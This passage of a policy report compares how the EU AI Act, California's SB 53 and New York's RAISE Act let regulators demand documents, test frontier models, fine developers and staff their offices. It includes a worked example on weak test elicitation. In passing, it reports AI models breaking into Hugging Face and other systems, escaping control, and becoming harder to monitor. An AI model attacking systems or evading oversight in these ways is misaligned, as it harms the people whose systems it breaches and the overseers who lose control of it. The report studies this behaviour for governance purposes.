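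Interim measures require an apparent infringement as well as danger. The Commission could often find one, since Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks and a plainly dangerous model suggests that its developer has not. A developer might have more success challenging the Commission's power to order interim measures at all. Articles 90 to 93 and 101 do not mention them, and the Commission adopted the regulation under clauses that let it set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. A court could decide that a temporary sales ban goes beyond such arrangements.

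### Fines and the procedure behind them

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also take into account any commitments the developer made under a code of practice, which could lower the fine.

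A developer that refuses access for an evaluation can be fined for the refusal, even if its model is safe. Article 101 applies the same 3% cap to every infringement on its list, although Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. With a lower cap, a company that expected a bad result might have found it cheaper to refuse. Even with the 3% cap, a company might prefer a fine to a test that could lead to a recall, though the Commission could treat the refusal as a reason for stronger measures.

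Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. This minimum does not apply to information requests or demands for access. The Commission sets those deadlines case by case, considering the interests concerned, and may extend them if the developer gives good reasons. In an emergency, it could ask for access within days.

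The Commission can fine a developer for conduct up to five years old. Each new request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. Time when the case is in court doesn't count toward that limit. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report its developer through an AI Office channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the Commission opens proceedings after such a company's formal complaint, it must hear the company's views before closing the proceedings without a fine.

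### What the states can do

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can seek it, by suing the developer. The penalty applies to a large developer that makes a prohibited false statement or fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework.

In New York, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Three violations could therefore cost a developer $3 million in California and $7 million in New York.

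These sums are small for the companies concerned. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A state could raise the total by treating each model or each missing report as a separate violation, but SB 53 sets no rule for counting violations. A large developer probably worries more about the publicity of a lawsuit, and the internal documents it might reveal, than about the penalty.

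Both states impose these civil penalties only on large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents. A start-up with no revenue that concealed such an incident would break the law in either state but would not face these penalties.

Without going to court, New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can also impose civil penalties for certain violations of the rules on disclosure statements and on funding the office. Its power to write regulations may prove more useful. If DIGIT required a specific figure, the Attorney General could sue when it was missing instead of having to prove that a vague summary was misleading.

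### Whether a state can get at a model

Unlike Article 92, the two state acts entitle officials to documents and reports but not to the model itself. DIGIT probably could not add a right of access to the model by regulation, because its rulemaking power seems to be limited to information.

The attorneys general also have general investigative powers that are much older than either act. California's attorney general can subpoena records and testimony before filing a lawsuit, and did so in the OpenAI investigation. New York's can issue subpoenas when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business, and can ask a court to stop the conduct. By subpoenaing test logs, a state could learn roughly what the Commission can learn through Article 91.

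A model's weights are a file, so a state lawyer could argue that a subpoena covers them. The developer would resist. Even if the state won, it would need expensive hardware and the developer's software to run the model.

The state can get better access once a lawsuit has begun, because the rules of civil procedure in both states let each side inspect and test relevant material that the other holds. In its case against OpenAI, California could in principle ask a judge to let its experts run the models involved. The judge would decide how much access they needed and how to protect trade secrets, perhaps after months of argument. The Commission can demand access without going to court first and before accusing the developer of anything.

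General law also offers remedies beyond the money that the state can win under SB 53's penalty clause. In its lawsuit, California calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a long-established claim that allows a court to order a defendant to stop a harmful activity.

| | European Commission | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Article 91 request | Subpoena under general law | Subpoena under general law; DIGIT can add reporting rules |
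| Test the model | Article 92, up to employee-level access | Not under SB 53; possibly through a court during a lawsuit | Not under the RAISE Act; possibly through a court during a lawsuit |
| Stop a model | Article 93 or interim measures | Not under SB 53; possibly by court order under general law | Not on safety grounds under the RAISE Act; possibly by court order under general law |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; separate DIGIT penalties |
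| Who imposes it | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | A court | A court, or DIGIT for some violations |

### How regulators have used their powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to dozens of companies on 24 August 2026, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, says that companies with systemic-risk models were also asked about Article 55.

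This was close to what Christoph had recommended in May. He argued that early requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice would set a baseline for supervision and reveal weak practices before they became normal. Waiting for a disaster would have suggested that the Office meant only to react.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models soon led the Commission to question both companies more closely. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. The requests were public by 9 October,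 as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) shows.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, describes the Commission's later questions. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question is especially relevant to Anthropic, because METR had doubted whether the company's monitoring would detect serious misbehaviour.

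On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not gone beyond Article 91 information requests in its most prominent case. No Article 92 evaluation, order or fine against any other developer has become public.

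If proceedings open, the companies will probably rely on the Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. This fits the wording of Article 55, which covers systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. The Commission also could not fine anyone until 2 August, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so its case would be safer if it concerned failings that continued after that date.

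Four months without a fine is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Companies still took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. Christoph also warns that the AI Office has fewer staff than the teams that handled those cases.

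Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter reported by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. The groups note that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The episode with the voluntary documents supports this request, because the AI Office has so far responded to inadequate documents by requesting more.

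California was the first of the three to take a developer to court, although its AI law gives it much weaker powers. It sued OpenAI in November, less than two months after a subpoena. The state did not need to wait for an evaluation or send preliminary findings, but it now has to prove its case to a judge. No penalty under SB 53 has become public.

New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act before 1 January 2027. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit, which was still hiring, to pursue violations of the act and other AI safety laws.

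### The federal threat to the state laws

Federal action could remove the state duties. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. It directed the US Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most objectionable ones. Under the order, states that keep such laws could also lose some federal broadband funding. The order also called for a bill that would replace many state rules with a national framework.

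An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court. It could argue that California burdens trade between states by in effect regulating companies nationwide, but this argument looks weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on how farmers anywhere must keep pigs whose pork is sold in the state. SB 53 also treats Californian developers the same as those from elsewhere.

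The constitutional right to free speech offers a better basis for a challenge, because it also limits what a government can force a company to say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California sided with X against parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give opinions on a controversial subject, namely how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe. California could reply that most of what the law requires is factual, such as which tests a company ran and what the results were.

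The argument is stronger against a duty to describe one's "approaches" to risk than against a duty to report a score. Laws that rely on publication are also more vulnerable to it than a law that required only a test and a confidential report of the result to a regulator.

The task force has no publicly known suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and Congress has not overridden either law. New York is registering developers on the assumption that its act will take effect on time.

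Congress could displace the state laws more reliably than a court could, since federal statutes take precedence over state ones. But Uuk, summarising the *Financial Times*, notes that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A bill that only overrode state rules is now less likely to pass, though a stricter federal law could still replace them.

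If a court struck down SB 53 alone, California could still sue developers for fraud or public nuisance. But fraud would be harder to prove, because developers would no longer have to publish the frameworks and test summaries that the state can compare with their conduct.

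## The staff, money and expertise of the regulators

The Commission can test a model and the states can sue its developer, but both need staff with the right skills. A regulator that runs its own evaluation needs engineers who can host the model and draw out its full ability. One that reviews a company's evaluation needs someone who can read the test logs and tell whether the company did too little to draw out that ability. Prosecuting a false statement requires a lawyer who can prove that the company did not do what it claimed.

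Running evaluations takes the most people. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute planned its early work. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks including checking the results and writing the report. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two on better elicitation and new attacks. The most thorough evaluations take several weeks. Specialists try to misuse the model, and the institute may also compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Even so, the institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find nearly everything a determined misuser would.

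These times assume that the tests already exist. Someone must first write the tasks, have experts grade sample answers to check the grading software, and measure how well people do on the same tasks.

### The AI Office

In December 2024 the AI Office had about 85 staff, and only about 30 of them worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people on that work within a year.

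By June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a Commission reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Departures or a different way of counting could explain the gap.

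Many of the other staff do unrelated work. The European Commission lists units for robotics, health and "societal good" alongside those for safety and compliance. The safety and compliance units had 71 people in total at the end of July, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts to them during 2027. In *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, McNeil (2026) mentions 38 additional people, who are presumably the same recruits.

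The new staff will also have new work, because the AI Office now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Officials who spend time on these systems, such as a shopping site's chatbot, will have less time to read test logs.

The office has people who know how to run evaluations. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds, and that the safety unit attracted staff from Google and the UK institute. But it also reports that the unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, though applications for the adviser's post had closed months earlier. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, is now the adviser. The Commission normally hires only EU citizens for such jobs, which excludes many specialists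 in London and San Francisco.

The scientific panel adds expertise but few working hours, since most of its members have university jobs. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) dated the panel's formal start to August 2025 but warned of delays. Politis reported almost a year later that the panel had only recently held its first meeting, which left little time to prepare before the Commission's powers took effect.

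*Article 64* of the EU AI Act promises the office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum. The office buys some of its evaluation capacity from contractors. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth €9.08 million for technical help with AI safety, split into six lots. Five covered particular kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covered software to test AI agents. The lots average about €1.5 million each, enough to pay a small specialist team for a few years but not to build a testing laboratory.

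Pour Demain, which signed the open letter calling for evaluations and fines, has judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Christoph reports that the group recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He does not say how the number was calculated, so it is safer to treat it as an informed estimate than as a measured need. The present 71 staff and 40 new posts would make 111, at least 49 short of the target, and some of those people work on other parts of the Act.

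Whether 111 people are enough depends on how much of their work is testing models and how much is reading reports. If four people spent the Code of Practice's 20 business days on each of the four compulsory risks, testing one model would take 320 person-days, or nearly a year and a half of one person's time. Twenty full-time testers, about half the safety unit, could then test about 14 models a year. A close reading of a Model Report might take two people two weeks, so the same twenty could read about 220 reports a year. On these assumptions, the office can read every report it receives but has to choose which models to test.

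### New York's two offices

On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who will be its deputy director. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer who headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. His background suits an office that registers companies, receives incident reports and checks whether documents are complete. But DIGIT must also report every year on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act, which will require someone who can judge evaluations.

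DIGIT should be able to afford technical specialists. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large developers pay pro rata shares of all direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The Department of Financial Services, DIGIT's parent, already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. If DIGIT hired ten specialists at a full cost of $400,000 a year each and divided the bill equally among eight developers, each developer would pay $500,000 a year, at most 0.1% of its revenue.

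The assessments cover the cost of administering the act's obligations, however, and the act does not require developers to submit models for government testing. A developer could reasonably object to paying for a state laboratory, but it would have a much weaker case against paying for people to read its reports.

The attorney general's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit is a team of investigators and lawyers. Its incoming head, Cristy Phillips, was a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, EconoTimes reports. The unit will also assist investigators elsewhere in the office and draft policy proposals. Phillips's experience suits cases about false statements, but the unit will need a specialist, on staff or hired from outside, for cases that depend on whether a test was sound.

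### California's scattered capacity

California has divided the work among agencies with other main jobs. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and the summaries of in-house risk, mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It has gained at least one AI specialist, Michael Chen, who moved there from Oxford and helped write the report on SB 53 cited here under Ziosi. Two other contributors to the report now work for developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate how the state competes for staff with the companies it supervises. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

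The Attorney General's office has shown that it can take a developer to court quickly. Its lawyers can hire expert witnesses for the case against OpenAI, and OpenAI will hire its own. This may be enough for one lawsuit, but it does not give the state anyone whose regular job is to read each new system card and notice, for example, that a company made one attempt when it had promised ten.

The Government Operations Agency can run its register of auditors with mostly clerical staff. It will also need people who can recognise a bad benchmark or method when it starts designating verification organisations, and it has until 2028 to find them.

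CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned in SB 53, is still at the design stage. The statute assigns the design to a consortium within the same agency, which must report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. The cluster is meant for research and wider public access to computing, and SB 53 reserves no time on it for regulators. They could perhaps use it to test models whose weights anyone can download, but to test a closed model they would need the developer's weights, which SB 53 does not let them demand.

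### The British and American testers

The UK's AI Security Institute is much better equipped to test models than any of the state offices. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly eight times the full value of the Commission's tender. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier systems. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute also quickly got past the filter on GPT-5.3-Codex, which is better evidence of its skill than its budget is.

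The AI Security Institute also tests models from developers that have no agreement with it. It found that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The institute has no right of access to closed models, so it depends on the developers' goodwill, and without access even first-rate testers can do very little. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, the second model it had declined to submit in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. Weeks earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons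 science committee, had asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in a letter about the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The loss of access makes her question more pressing.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) calls the centre "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

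The centre's independence is also in doubt. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The federal framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little way to tell how thoroughly the centre has tested a model.

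### What a regulator could borrow

Regulators can get some of this capacity for free. The UK institute publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and any agency with enough hardware could use it to repeat the work on DeepSeek V4-Pro without asking permission. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale worked with the US centre to build DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies assess the risks of AI in chemistry. A state could use such a benchmark, but should know that Meta, which also develops models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

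Confidential results are harder to obtain. An institute that gets access by agreement with a developer would probably need the developer's consent to share its findings. A regulator could instead ask the developer for the institute's report, through an Article 91 request in the EU or a subpoena in either state. The regulator would then need only staff who could understand the report.

The Commission could also try to borrow the testers themselves, since it can appoint outside experts for an Article 92 evaluation. A public institute might qualify, but the Commission would have to consider the institute's dealings with developers. The UK institute, for example, has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The British government might also hesitate to help enforce EU law against American companies. Hiring individual testers, as the AI Office has done, avoids most of these difficulties.

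The AI Office could also get help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which already supports the Commission department that houses the Office. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, Pisonero Hernández reports. Under Article 92, the Commission can get access on its own terms rather than those a developer offers. But the US government could try to block even that access. Earlier in 2026, according to Stan, it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order could leave a developer unable to comply with both the US government and a Commission demand for access.

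California and New York would naturally seek help from the US centre. However, neither state's act entitles it to that help, and the centre answers to an administration that wants to override state AI laws. The states could still reach an agreement with the centre, but neither should rely on one when planning its staffing.

The capacities of these bodies in early December 2026 are very uneven.

| Body | Run an evaluation | Judge an evaluation | Act against a false statement |
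|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, for a few models a year; none under Article 92 is public | Yes | Yes, through Commission fines for misleading replies |
| DIGIT | No | Not yet, judging by its first hire | Only for false disclosure statements |
| New York Attorney General | No | Only with hired experts | Yes, from January 2027 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No | To a small extent | No |
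| California Attorney General | No | Only with hired experts | Yes |
| California Government Operations Agency | No | Needed by 2028 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, if the developer agrees or the weights are public | Yes | No |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Yes, on a small scale and by agreement | Yes | No |

The states' most urgent shortage is of experienced evaluators, and it is also the cheapest to fix. Two or three at DIGIT, and as many at the Office of Emergency Services, could read every report that the handful of large developers file and tell the attorneys general which ones warrant a subpoena.

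## Which model depends less on the regulator's technical capacity

The state laws clearly depend less than the EU AI Act on officials who understand model evaluations. A handful of evaluators could read everything that California and New York receive, while the AI Office has dozens of specialists and would still have to choose which models to test. But the states need fewer such officials partly because their laws leave out the work that requires them. A fair comparison has to separate those omissions from cases where the states do the same work with less expertise.

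### Who needs technical skill for what

Overseeing a developer's evaluations involves six tasks: setting the standard, running the test, judging whether the test was adequate, noticing falsehoods and omissions, proving a breach, and choosing a remedy. The table shows who needs technical skill for each task.

| Task | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | AI Office, which has to keep up with the state of the art | Developer | Developer; also DIGIT, if it writes rules on the detail frameworks must give |
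| Run the test | Developer and external evaluators; AI Office or its appointed experts if the Commission uses Article 92 | Developer | Developer |
| Judge whether the test was adequate | AI Office | No official, unless the framework promises an adequate test | Same as California |
| Notice a falsehood or omission | AI Office, because few others see the full report | Readers of the public documents; Office of Emergency Services for confidential summaries | Readers of the public documents; DIGIT for confidential summaries |
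| Prove a breach | AI Office for a weak test; lawyers are enough for a missing report or a refused request | Lawyers are enough for a precise promise; expert witnesses for a vague or technical one | Same as California |
| Choose a remedy | AI Office, which has to judge whether safeguards would work or a recall is justified | Very little skill needed: a court sets a penalty | Very little skill needed: a court sets a penalty |

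Developers do most of the testing under all three laws. The EU's Code of Practice adds external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what developers might have to show these evaluators, including the model's written reasoning and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). The AI Office may also run its own tests but has not yet done so.

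The state model reduces the regulator's technical work mainly in setting the standard, judging adequacy and choosing a remedy. It helps much less with noticing omissions. To tell whether a summary leaves something out, a California official needs the same understanding of elicitation as an EU official, and has less information to work from because signatories of the Code send EU regulators their full results.

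Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from general release in April 2026 shows how the remedies differ. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision. Since August, the Commission has been able to order a similar restriction for a model on the EU market, but it would have to judge how dangerous the model was. Under SB 53, a court only has to decide how severe a violation was and set a penalty of up to $1 million.

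### One test under three laws

Suppose that in 2027 a developer gives its new model 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and the model solves 30. The developer reports a score of 30% and, because this is below its 50% threshold for withholding a model, releases the model in Europe and the United States. All three laws cover the model, and the developer has signed the Code.

How the model would score with three attempts depends on how its chances vary from task to task.

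| Chance of success per attempt | Expected score with one attempt | Expected score with three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 66% |
| 50% on half the tasks, 10% on the other half | 30% | 57% |
| 100% on 30 tasks, 0% on the other 70 | 30% | 30% |

If the model has the same 30% chance of solving every task, three independent attempts give an expected score of about 66% (1 − 0.7³), the highest possible for a model that averages 30% on one attempt. If it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. An official who knows only the published 30% can therefore place the three-attempt score only between 30% and 66%, a range that includes the threshold. The test logs contain one result per task, so someone would have to run the model again to find out which side of the threshold it falls on.

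**In the EU**, the single attempt is probably a breach, whatever a new run would show. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what a misuser could do, and a hacker can usually try again without penalty. Repeated attempts are also common in the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic reported results over five attempts in some of its weapons tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have allowed at least ten in hacking tests. The Commission could therefore prove the breach from the developer's report and its rivals' published methods, without testing the model.

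The Commission would need access to the model to decide what to do next. If three attempts also gave 30%, a modest fine might be enough. If they gave 66%, the developer would be selling a model that exceeded its own limit, and the Commission would have to consider extra safeguards or a recall.

The developer could defend giving the model only one attempt. One attempt is acceptable in the lighter tests that companies run during development, as long as the full assessment before release is more thorough. It could also be realistic if a failed attempt would lock the attacker out or alert the victim. Or the developer might have given the model one very long attempt with unlimited restarts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognises alternative methods that are more efficient and achieve equal or better safety. An official would need to know something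 about hacking to judge whether a claimed lockout was realistic.

In California and New York, the same test is lawful if the developer commits in its framework to one attempt per task and reports the result truthfully. In California, it is probably also lawful if the framework does not mention attempts. Omitting them is riskier in New York, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer assesses its thresholds.

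The developer would break both state laws if it announced that the model could solve no more than 30% of the tasks, unless a court found the statement honest and reasonable. It would also face liability if it had privately run a second test with three attempts, got 66% and published only the 30%. No official would have to test the model to prove the concealment, but the Attorney General would need the internal record of the second test, which a whistleblower or a subpoena could supply.

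A more ambitious framework changes this. METR (2025) offers developers a template, based on the EU's Code, that requires "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques". If the developer had included this requirement in its published framework, both states would require it to comply. The Attorney General would have to prove that one attempt falls short of the state of the art, the same question the Commission faces. The state would probably find this harder, since it has no right to access the model before a lawsuit and has to persuade a judge who may be unfamiliar with elicitation.

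A promise of "three independent attempts at each task" would have prevented the weak test just as well, and any lawyer could check whether the developer had kept it. The skill a state needs therefore depends heavily on how developers write their frameworks, and a state that encourages general promises of good testing makes its own work harder.

### Why disclosure needs fewer experts

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. If a statute required three attempts per evaluation task, that number might be out of date within a year, and an official would have to notice and propose a new one. Under the state laws, developers update their own frameworks.

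AEI's point about speed is a good argument against writing tests into a statute, but the AI Act does not do that either. Article 55 names no test and refers instead to the "state of the art", which can change without any change to the law. The AI Office therefore has to know the best current methods each time it judges a developer, and the standard it applies will be out of date if its officials cannot keep up.

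The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (lead writer Scott Singer) defends California's approach on slightly different grounds. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence about risks, which legislators can use to write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as a way to build the "information infrastructure" for future AI policy. If that is the main purpose, the state can start by finding out what companies do, without knowing in advance what a good test is.

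A regulator can also find many breaches of a disclosure law by reading documents. For example, a company may fail to publish a framework, release a model that scores above its published limit, or change the limit without publishing a reason. State lawyers have long experience of proving that a company broke a written promise. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex showed how much of a case someone can build from documents, but it also showed that a badly worded promise can make it necessary to settle technical questions.

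Publication also brings in readers whom the state does not pay, which is probably the best argument for the state laws. Academics, rivals, journalists and campaigners can compare a framework with a system card, and several groups already do. According to CSIS, the nonprofit SaferAI rated companies that had published their safety frameworks and found them all weak or very weak at managing risk, with the best scoring 34%. A state office with one specialist could use such ratings to decide what to read first.

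The EU gets much less of this help because it keeps the most useful documents confidential. If the developer in the example explained its single attempt only in its Model Report, outsiders could not criticise the explanation, and any flaw the AI Office missed would probably go unnoticed. This confidentiality makes the EU more dependent on its own staff than a duty to evaluate requires, and it could reduce that dependence by publishing more.

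But outsiders choose what they read, and a famous company's new model will attract more of them than an obscure company's revised framework. They also cannot sue a developer under either state law, because SB 53 lets only the Attorney General sue for penalties and New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue. An outsider's complaint is therefore useful only if someone in the state's office understands it well enough to act.

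Outsiders also can't help with risks from in-house use, because both states keep the summaries of those risks confidential. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from models that OpenAI was still testing. State officials have to find the flaws themselves, with fewer specialists than the AI Office and much shorter documents to work from.

### What the states gave up

State legislators removed duties that companies opposed, and the history of the laws suggests that they were not looking for an easier way to check evaluations. New York dropped its release ban, and California dropped compulsory outside evaluation. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments to SB 53 also simplified the disclosures, added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

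According to CSIS, state bills tend to lose their most controversial parts and move towards narrower disclosure duties. It calls the surviving measures a "minimum common denominator". The state laws may therefore require only modest expertise largely because of political compromise. ARI notes that Governor Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

It is fairer to compare how each regulator would answer the same question, such as whether a company followed its written framework. The EU's AI Office can answer this with about as little technical expertise as California can. A signatory of the Code must carry out its framework and, at least once a year while a model is on the market, review whether it has done so and record any departures and the reasons for them. A lawyer at the AI Office could request that review and compare it with the framework.

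Judging whether the test was good enough is harder. California would need as much expertise as the Commission to do it, and would have less access to the model. The AI Act thus contains most of what the state laws require, apart from publication, and adds a duty that takes specialists to enforce. On this comparison, disclosure needs less technical capacity because California does not judge the quality of the tests, rather than because disclosure makes them easier to check.

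Under these state laws, readers may learn very little from a truthful report. In the invented case, the developer would publish the same 30% whether three attempts would leave its model's score at 30% or raise it to 66%. The ban on false statements does not help, because the sentence is true either way. Only a better test could distinguish the two cases, and neither state requires one. METR's October review found a similar problem in a far more detailed report, where the evidence withheld from the public made Anthropic's monitoring look worse.

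The ban may even lead companies to say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the risk of a lawsuit gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers must still discuss it in the documents the law requires, but their staff could say less in interviews and blog posts. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened. If it did, outsiders would lose some of the material that makes them useful to the state.

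Small penalties also increase the state's need to catch violations. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the maximum penalty would be $1 million under SB 53 and $300 million under the AI Act. If California caught half of all violations and always won the maximum, the expected fine would be $500,000 per violation. The Commission could produce the same expected fine by catching about one violation in 600.

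These sums are maximums, and the Commission may never impose anything close to them. The publicity of a state lawsuit also deters companies. Even so, California's penalty is light, and a regulator that catches few violations needs a heavy one to deter the rest.

Carnegie's own argument implies that California cannot do without technical expertise for long. If SB 53 exists to produce evidence for later laws, someone in the state has to read that evidence and recognise when a result means little. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that SB 53 should not be the final chapter in how the United States governs advanced AI. The "trust but verify" approach therefore postpones much of the verification. This is sensible if the delay is short, but companies release new models every few weeks in the meantime.

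### The open letter on self-declared compliance

The EU also has a problem with trust. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell signed an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain to the EU's national leaders in the European Council. According to Uuk, the signatories argue that systemic risk changed fundamentally in 2026, as models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and some escaped control and attacked European computer systems.

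The letter is largely right that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. A Model Report contains far more than a Californian transparency report, but the developer writes both. The developer in the example could tell the AI Office that it had used strong elicitation. The AI Office would have to read the logs to discover that the developer had made only one attempt, and might have to run the model itself if the logs were incomplete. Without such checks, a strict standard gives the public little more than a published promise does, and may give them more false confidence.

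The letter slightly understates what the EU already has. External evaluators test many of the signatories' models, and the random samples in a Model Report let officials inspect some of the raw material. But developers choose the evaluators, and the exemptions could let them avoid outside testing for some models.

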